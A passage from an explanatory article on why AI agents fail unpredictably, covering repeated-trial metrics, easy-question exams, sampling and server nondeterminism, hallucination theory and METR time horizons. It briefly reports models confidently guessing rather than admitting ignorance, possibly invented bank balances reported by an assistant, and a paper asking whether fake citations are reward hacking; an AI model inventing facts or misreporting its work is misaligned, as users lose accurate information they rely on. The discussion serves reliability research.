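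Most agents coped well with injected faults and format changes, but rewording a request still lowered the accuracy of several models, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that agents handle technical failures better than rewording. The fault test may have been too gentle. In the published pseudocode, the test software picks 20% of tool calls to fail but itself retries each one up to three times, so only about 2% of calls would reach the agent as failures.

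The Thinkingbox results also suggest that agents recover less well than this. Li and colleagues classed 80% of failed runs, averaged across models, as failures to recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or a fruitless search. This category is broad, and they chose it first when a run fitted several categories, so the share is probably an overestimate. But unlike a time-out, many of these obstacles would not go away if the agent simply tried again.

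The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. Every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. This is probably the study's most relevant result for anyone who wants an assistant to handle an electricity bill, though it relies on GPT-4o's analysis of the transcripts.

The study has other limits. With 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers used one scaffold per benchmark, and E-Bench shows how much the choice of scaffold can matter. Some rewordings were not equivalent to the original questions. One GAIA question requires the agent to work out which country the Eiffel Tower is in and then find that country's capital, but a published rewording names Paris. The researchers also found that agents could get some GAIA answers from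 a stored file or from websites that had copied them, and they blocked both for the final version.

### Will more capable models be reliable anyway?

One objection to this research is that unreliability is a temporary problem. A model that always succeeds is also consistent, so developers could focus on capability and reliability would follow.

The arithmetic partly supports this, because an agent has less room to be inconsistent as its accuracy approaches 100%. If runs are independent, an agent that averages 90% can have a pass^8 from 0.43 (the erratic agent) to 0.90 (the steady one). At an average of 99% the range is 0.92 to 0.99, and at 99.9% it is 0.992 to 0.999.

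Rabanser and colleagues reply that today's agents are far below that level on realistic tasks. They also expect researchers to keep making harder benchmarks as models improve. Users will probably also hand over harder tasks once assistants can do the easy ones.

The measurements fall between the two positions. On Princeton's public leaderboard, the six most accurate agents also have the six highest reliability scores. But some of that agreement comes from the formula. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it would appear more predictable just by succeeding more often.

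Newer evidence supports the objection somewhat more. The number of Thinkingbox tasks passed on every attempt was far higher for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which the Princeton researchers did not test, than for any other model. Opus 5 also had the highest pass^3, 78.8%, on the 17 programming tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026). But GPT-6 Astra had a lower average on Thinkingbox than GPT-5.4, so a higher success rate can't explain its consistency. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.4 but had fewer tasks that it passed on every attempt. More capable models have tended to be more reliable, but the link is too weak for a buyer to infer reliability from capability, so someone has to run repeated tests on each model.

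### How many successes are enough?

Suppose a developer wants to show that an assistant gets a particular bill payment wrong less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs would be 0.999^n, which drops below 5% when n reaches 2,995. The developer therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to support the claim at 95% confidence. If one run fails, the developer needs about 4,700 runs in total.

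Published benchmarks fall far short of this for any single task. Twenty successes out of 20 on Thinkingbox rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at the same level of confidence. Five out of five, the best possible result in the Princeton study, rules out only rates above 45%. A tester would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to support 99.999% accuracy, the top of the Princeton group's range for unattended, high-stakes work.

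The choice of tasks matters as much as the number of runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates the uncertainty in an average score into chance variation between runs of the same task and real differences between tasks. Running each task more times reduces only the uncertainty from chance variation. Testers have to add tasks to learn about the differences between them, and this works only if the tasks resemble the ones users will bring.

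A developer might run an assistant 100 times on bills from each of 30 utilities and see 3,000 successes. If 1% of utilities print bills that the assistant always misreads, there is a 74% chance that none of them is among the 30. The true failure rate across utilities would then be 1 in 100, ten times the 1 in 1,000 that the developer thought the test had ruled out. One run for each of 3,000 randomly chosen utilities would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

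## Why do capable models fail at easy tasks and vary from one try to the next?

Tests in simulated shops and airlines measure how often agents fail, but they are a poor way to find out why, because a failed run might come from a misread policy, a bad search or a confusing customer. In November 2026, a team at Google published a much simpler test in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The test involved no tools or conversation, and gave 18 models short questions that most people can answer in about a minute.

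### An exam of easy questions

One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what color the third letter of each word is in a picture of a neon sign. The researchers began with social media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if the mistake looked absurd for such a capable system.

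They then wrote variants of each question by renaming things, reordering clauses or rearranging the picture, while keeping the logic the same. At least one model also had to get each variant wrong. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper, and the researchers dropped the question and its variants if fewer than three people solved it. After an audit for ambiguous wording and wrong answers, 136 families of four questions remained (544 questions). People had answered the remaining originals correctly 90.8% of the time. The researchers did not test people on the variants or ask anyone the same question twice.

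Each model answered every question six times. On single attempts, the five best models scored between 96% and 98%, higher than the people. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

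The leading models' errors clustered on particular questions. If the errors had been independent, a 3% error rate would have cut the figure to 61%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, since they solve nearly every family at least once. This standard is generous, because one right answer in 16 meets it. A model that fails the same question six times out of six probably can't answer it, even if it can answer a similar one.

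Mistakes in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Another model sorted the errors into these categories, and when a second model repeated the sorting, the share was 72%. This weakness affects assistants that work from a photograph of a paper bill or use screenshots to click through a website, but not those that read the text of an emailed bill.

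The exam can't show how often assistants fail at ordinary requests, because the researchers chose questions that some model had already failed. But it shows that new models still make this kind of mistake, since 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions.

### Drawing each word at random

Some of the variation between attempts is deliberate. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. The software then adds that token to the text, and the model calculates new probabilities for the next one.

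A single randomly chosen word can change the rest of a task. Suppose a model is booking a dental appointment for Thursday and, when it fills in the day, gives "Thursday" a probability of 90% and "Tuesday" 10%. About one booking in ten will be for the wrong day, and the confirmation message and calendar entry will probably repeat the mistake.

Developers control the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

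new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 98.8% and 1.2%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, so at "temperature 0" the software picks that token every time.

An assistant often gives different outputs for the same text even at temperature 0, which should make its output identical each time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two older models changed their verdicts when judging the same material repeatedly. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

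### Why a busy server can change the answer

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a model with only a few digits of precision, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But if it added the two 4s first and then added 1,000, it would get 1,008, which it would round to 1,010.

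A model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. The rounding differences are usually too small to matter, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which the model completes a sentence with "eggs" on one run and "butter" on the next, with sampling turned off both times.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He showed that the order of the additions varies mainly because the server handles different numbers of requests together. To save time, servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The same request can therefore get a different answer when the service is busier. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a graphics processor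 does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, but He ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one processor and got exactly the same result every time.

He then sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so the difference was harmless, but the same mechanism could replace one date or payee with another if the model rated the two almost equally.

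Small numerical differences affect models more when they write out long reasoning before answering, because an early difference can change the rest of the reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a small reasoning model without sampling on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Its accuracy on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of up to 9%, though with so few problems, a few changed answers move the score a lot. The variation almost disappeared when the computer kept more digits in its calculations.

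Developers can also remove the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. A developer who runs a model on its own servers can choose to accept the slowdown, but one who rents access to somebody else's model depends on the provider to make the change.

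### The same request in different words

Even a perfectly repeatable model would be guaranteed to give the same response only to exactly the same text. An Alexa skill would have matched requests for "Friday morning" and "Friday AM" to the same booking intent and then run the same code. A current model instead calculates its probabilities from the exact tokens it receives, without first matching the request to an intent. Training on many phrasings usually makes the results similar, but it doesn't guarantee that both requests will lead to the same tool call.

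Evidence is mixed on how much wording affects reliability. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reviews research which found that rewording a request makes models' tool calls less accurate, with much of the loss coming from the values they fill in. Agents that handle email sometimes leave out actions when the user asks indirectly. The wording of a tool's description can change how often a model selects that tool by a factor of ten. But in one simulated benchmark, agents coped with paraphrased requests better than with most other disturbances.

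These findings may be compatible. A paraphrase that keeps the day, the time and the name of the practice still includes all the information the task requires, but with an indirect request the model must first infer that the user wants something done. Rigid scoring may also explain some of the apparent sensitivity to wording. One study in the review found that models' rankings became consistent across wordings when another model graded the answers.

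Humanity's First Exam suggests that small changes to a question can still make the best models fail. Among the top 12 models, a model that made any mistakes in a family of four variants usually made them on only one variant and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models answered it incorrectly in 78 of 108 attempts, but gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three variants combined. The researchers had checked by hand that its logic matched the others and that its answer was unambiguous.

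Developers can reduce this sensitivity by training and testing on more varied requests, but that won't remove it, because users will always find wordings that nobody tried. This also explains part of the accuracy loss that the Princeton researchers measured when they reworded their tasks.

### The jagged frontier

Kelly and colleagues contrast these elementary failures with a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. AI helped produce the proof in the same month. Researchers call this uneven boundary between what models can and can't do the "jagged frontier". A 2023 Harvard Business School working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on how AI affects office work popularized the phrase.

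On the exam, models mostly didn't find the same things difficult as people did, which makes it harder for users to judge in advance which tasks to delegate. People did worst on mathematics and reasoning, with 76% and 77% of the original questions correct, and best on pictures, with 84%. The models showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling from 98% on mathematics to 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean the two orders were exactly reversed.

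The way the researchers chose the questions may exaggerate this reversal. They included only questions that a model had answered incorrectly at least once. To make a model fail at logical deduction, the writers probably needed an unusually tricky question, which would also be hard for people, whereas an easy question about a picture would be enough. The result is good evidence that difficulty for people doesn't reliably predict difficulty for models, but weaker evidence that the two are generally opposed.

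A model's abilities depend on its training data and on the form in which it receives a problem. Counting letters is a well-known example. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a leading model of the time, was asked in ten attempts how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. A model might receive the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than eight letters. The related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got the right answer by spelling out the word one letter at a time.

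Familiar material can also mislead a model. In 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail the researchers had changed, or it accepted a false premise. Most text that resembles the puzzle leads to the usual answer, so the model is very likely to give that answer. A model could make a similar mistake with a familiar-looking utility bill that prints last month's balance where most companies print the amount due.

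Rewards during training probably add to the unevenness. Developers can give a model millions of mathematics and programming problems and let a program check its answers. It is much harder to check automatically whether an assistant booked the appointment a particular person would have wanted. Models have also learned to catch many of their own mistakes by reasoning at length, but this helps far more with text than with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, the share of mathematics families it passed on all 16 answers rose from 55% to 98%, while the share of vision families rose only from 67% to 70%. Extra reasoning can correct a miscalculation, but it is less useful if the model misread the picture.

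Once developers know about a gap, they can often close it, as they did with letter counting. But they can't list all the gaps in advance, so models become more capable while their abilities remain uneven.

### Why models make things up

Hallucinations need a further explanation, because a model can always answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, trace them to two stages in a model's development. They published a revised version of the argument in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

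The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Kalai and colleagues assume, generously, that everything in this text is true. They then imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones of the kind found in the text and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The model can act as a judge in this test. If E is the set of plausible falsehoods and |E| is their number, the model counts as accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. The team proves that

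err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, err_iiv is the share of test statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration by comparing how often the model's own statements exceed the threshold with how often the true statements do. When δ and |V|/|E| are small, a model that can't tell true statements from false ones must generate false ones.

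In the proof, the judge can be wrong in two ways. If it accepts a falsehood, the model has given that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice its weight in the test. If it rejects a truth, the model has given that truth too little probability. A calibrated model still has to produce low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the text, and most of these will be false because falsehoods greatly outnumber truths. Pretraining pushes the calibration gap δ toward zero, because whenever there is a gap, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

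Whether a model can tell truth from falsehood depends on the kind of fact. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other facts, and for every correct date there are 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model has never seen using a method from Alan Turing, which takes the share of observations that occur exactly once as an estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

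The exact bound is lower, because it subtracts several corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, sr is the share of facts that appear once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With perfect calibration, the 20% becomes about 18% for 100 million examples and only about 8% for one million. The bound gives no minimum error rate for facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get these wrong.

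After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it helpful and truthful, and they could teach it to admit ignorance at this stage. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average (0.1 points) than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

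In an experiment that illustrates the effect, researchers had four leading models of late 2025 answer 4,326 factual questions twice and decline to answer when a model's two responses disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also reduced correct answers from 71% to 61%. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would pick the version that gave about three times as many wrong answers. Benchmarks for agents can create the same incentive. If only correct payments count, an agent that stops to ask which of two bills to pay scores no better than one that pays the wrong bill. Changing the scoring rules could remove that incentive.

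### How far the explanation reaches

The mathematical bound applies to "base" models, which have been pretrained but not yet turned into assistants. Later training can break the link between probability and frequency that the proof relies on, so Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate, though it would handle only a narrow range of questions.

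Other papers are more pessimistic. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some hallucination is guaranteed and that scoring rules only amplify it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The disagreement is partly about definitions. No model can answer every question correctly, but a model can decline some questions instead of answering them.

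The theory also fails to explain some common hallucinations. Authors and publishers mention books and articles in many places, so few references should appear only once, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. Their definition of truth is another weak point. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in the 2024 theory from which this one developed, a "fact" is anything that the source documents could contain. By that definition, a true statement that never appears in Wikipedia is a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. The newer version assumes that statements are already divided into valid ones and errors, which avoids the problem but doesn't explain how to divide them.

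*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues against the incentive explanation on the grounds that a model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and staying silent. Rewards can therefore change the style of what it generates but not the need to generate something. This is a fair warning against picturing a model as a student who decides to bluff. However, "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training can make it more probable. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5-mini declines many factual questions that o4-mini answers, and it makes far fewer errors, although its accuracy is slightly lower.

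It is harder to say how much of the problem comes from incentives and how much from missing knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the research, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them in an experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer, because a model has similarly little information in both cases but the honest response differs.

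An assistant paying a bill gets most of the facts it needs from the record, not from the model's memory, so the theory about rare facts doesn't explain why a model might misread $84.20 as $842.00. The theory is more relevant when a fact is missing, such as the utility's account number or the dentist's telephone number, and the model supplies a plausible one. A search often finds the missing fact, but when it doesn't, a model trained to guess may still guess. The bank balances that Muse reported to a Meta employee would fit this pattern if they were invented.

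### Repeatable errors are still errors

Randomness is the only one of these causes that developers can remove completely, by turning off sampling and fixing the order of the additions. More varied training, better handling of images and access to reliable records can reduce the others, but none of these measures covers every request.

Removing randomness also doesn't make a model more accurate in general. Suppose a model that samples its answers pays one bill correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and each bill has only one wrong amount it might pay instead. At temperature 0, it always pays the first bill correctly and the second incorrectly. The average accuracy is 50% either way. With a different mix of bills, removing randomness could increase or reduce the number of errors.

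*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check whether programmers' changes to code had altered what the code did. At temperature 0, the model caught only 58.5% of the changes that had, substantially fewer than at its default setting. This was a single run, so it doesn't prove that sampling helps, but it is a good reason not to assume that temperature 0 is safer.

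An agent that acts the same way each time can still be wrong each time. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analyzed 8,000 runs and found that consistent behavior usually went with correct answers. On the hardest questions, however, consistent agents gave answers marked wrong in 52 of 61 cases. Some of these were probably scoring mistakes, and questions chosen for their difficulty should have a high failure rate. Still, a user who saw one of these agents repeat its answer would have had no reason to trust that answer more.

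Randomness can matter very little for the best models. With sampling on, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions on Humanity's First Exam correctly on a single attempt, and its chance of answering the same question correctly four times in a row was 97.5%. Nearly all its errors therefore recurred every time, so turning sampling off could hardly have reduced them.

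## How do errors build up over a long task?

Unlike a short exam question, an errand takes a series of steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. In the simplest model, every step has the same probability of success, p, regardless of what happened before, and the agent never repairs an error. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, an agent completes a three-step bill payment 97% of the time, but a 50-step job, such as planning and booking a family trip, only 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the 50-step job 95% of the time.

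The same arithmetic can support pessimism or optimism. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to find the number of steps, H, that a model can complete with success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long with the same reliability.

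### Repairing some mistakes and repeating others

Real agents do repair errors. For example, an assistant that finds nothing when it searches a mailbox for "electric bill" can search for the name of the utility instead. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step repaired 80% of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step would be 99.8%, and its success rate over 50 steps would rise from 61% to 90%.

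An agent can repair a mistake only if it gets some sign of the mistake and the step is reversible. A programming agent gets plenty of signs, because faulty code often crashes. But an agent that books a dental appointment for the wrong day gets the same kind of confirmation as it would for the right day. In two-thirds of the failed runs on the Thinkingbox benchmark, the last tool response contained no explicit error.

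Other mistakes make later ones more likely. Sometimes the reason is obvious, as when an agent notes down the wrong date and then copies it into the calendar. Sinha and colleagues looked for a subtler effect, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

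All but the smallest models got the first addition right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the running total correct for 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though the researchers scored each addition separately, whether or not the previous total was right.

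This could have happened because the record was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on the 100th turn. With an error-free record, the largest models were still almost perfect, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy fell, and larger models were no less susceptible than smaller ones. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue an error-filled record with more errors.

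Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 had about the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in every 10,000 additions.

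These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer assistants that reason before acting are probably less prone to imitating their own mistakes. However, Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in the more realistic tasks of simulated household chores, online shopping and GAIA. Reasoning also offers only limited protection when a later step depends on an earlier one. If an assistant has recorded the utility's account number incorrectly, it can reason perfectly from that number and still pay the wrong account.

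### What happens on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured how success changes with length on more realistic work. They wrote 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and grouped them by how long a person would need. Ten models with downloadable weights attempted each task three times. With a basic scaffold, their average results were:

| Time a person would need | Success on a single attempt |
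|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The study defines its reliability curve using pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, but its tables give the success rate for single attempts. Pass^k can't be higher than the single-attempt rate, so on average the models could have completed at most about half of the longest tasks on all three attempts.

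Success stopped falling after the two-hour mark, which the simple formula does not explain. Part of the explanation is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps it requires. Khanal and colleagues found that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Programming scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

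Khanal and colleagues argue that errors accumulate faster than the formula predicts, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. In one of their examples, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks. They assume that tasks of 30 minutes to two hours have four times as many steps, so the formula predicts 33% success, but the model achieved only 22%. However, those tasks take people at least six times as long as the shortest ones. If they also have six times as many steps, the formula predicts 19%, and the model did better than predicted. The result therefore depends on how many more steps the longer tasks have, which nobody measured precisely.

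They also recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each part. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks and 80% of the longest, and they estimate that splitting could raise the 80% to 93%. That seems too optimistic. If a job has four parts that must all succeed, its success rate is 0.93^4, or about 75%. Splitting a job helps if a person or program checks each part and the agent can redo the ones that fail.

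### METR's time horizon

Human time is still the most widely used measure of task length, largely because of METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a task and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same task, usually six times. For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

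ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here P is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that P falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which P is 50%.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

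METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and that agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work unattended for 27 hours. It also does not mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each of six runs, only about 3% of tasks would have had six identical results.

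The figures are also rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the older set of tasks contained few long ones. METR (2026) lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% after correcting a modeling mistake. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in late November, found that systematic errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

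### Is the risk of failure constant?

A 50% success rate is too low for a task like paying bills. A user would want to know the longest task that an agent completes 99% or 99.9% of the time, but METR does not report those horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Estimating a 99% horizon therefore requires extrapolation, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

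Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple shape. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, showed that a constant hazard could explain METR's results. Under this model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. It is the p^n formula again, with minutes in place of steps. Each agent has a half-life, h, like a radioactive substance, and its success rate on a task of length t is

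P = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life is the same as the 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours, a 99% horizon of 23 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of 2 minutes.

METR's 80% horizons have been shorter than the constant-hazard model predicts. According to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes instead of the predicted 44, and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, was 20 minutes instead of 30. If GPT-5's ratio of 80% horizon to 50% horizon still held, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours.

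Ord gave up the constant-hazard model in February 2026, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes this version, which adds a parameter, k:

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard is constant. When k is below 1, the hazard is highest at the start and then declines. The estimates were about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on longer tasks but less on shorter ones. Applied to a 27-hour horizon, the two versions give very different results at high success rates:

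| Success rate | Horizon with constant hazard (k = 1) | Horizon with declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 2 seconds |

The bottom rows can't be taken literally, because hardly any task takes a person two seconds. METR's S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better than the declining-hazard curve, and Ord notes that it can give a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the declining-hazard curve does. He slightly prefers the declining-hazard curve because he finds it more plausible in principle, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

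The decline in estimated hazard with task length also doesn't show that agents become more careful as they work. METR's horizons are based on whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong, so the hazard is estimated by comparing tasks of different lengths. GPT-5's results suggest another explanation for the decline. If some tasks are beyond an agent however short they are, and it handles the others comfortably, many of its failures will occur on short tasks. The estimated hazard will then decline with length even if the agent's behavior never changes.

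### From software tasks to errands

Paying an electricity bill might take a person five minutes. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would fail at about one payment in 470 if the hazard is constant, and one in 47 if it declines. Both estimates also assume that paying a bill is like the tasks METR uses, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Those tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score the result.

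Errands depend much more on things outside the agent's control. A utility company may have redesigned its website, or the login page may ask for a code that only the user's phone receives. A dental practice may give a slot to somebody else before the agent confirms it. These obstacles have little to do with how long the errand takes. An agent that can't get the login code will fail at a two-minute payment just as it would at a two-hour job. It also has fewer chances to repair mistakes than a programmer who can rerun a program, because it can't always take back a payment or an email.

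Even for software, the time a short task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it will be for an AI agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, the range that probably includes most errands.

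METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) left benchmarks out of its main analysis if the time humans take on a task predicted success too weakly for a horizon to be meaningful.

Results from messier work also give reason to doubt that horizons carry over between kinds of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google about work inside those companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's comparison uses estimates extrapolated from other benchmark scores, not horizons that METR measured directly. It also can't provide a conversion rate for errands such as booking a dentist appointment, which are quite different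 from research at an AI company.

The simulated shop and airline tasks in τ-bench are closer to everyday errands, and Khanal and colleagues note that they take people only minutes. GPT-5 reached 80% success on software tasks that take people 25 minutes, yet GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, still failed 19% of its attempts at the shop tasks and 13% at the airline tasks. Faulty tasks probably account for some of those failures.

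## Can anyone tell in advance when an assistant will fail?

A better forecast than task length might come from the user, the model, or a separate program trained on records of what the model got right and wrong. Even a rough forecast would be useful, because the assistant could then hand the user any bill it is likely to misread.

### What users expect

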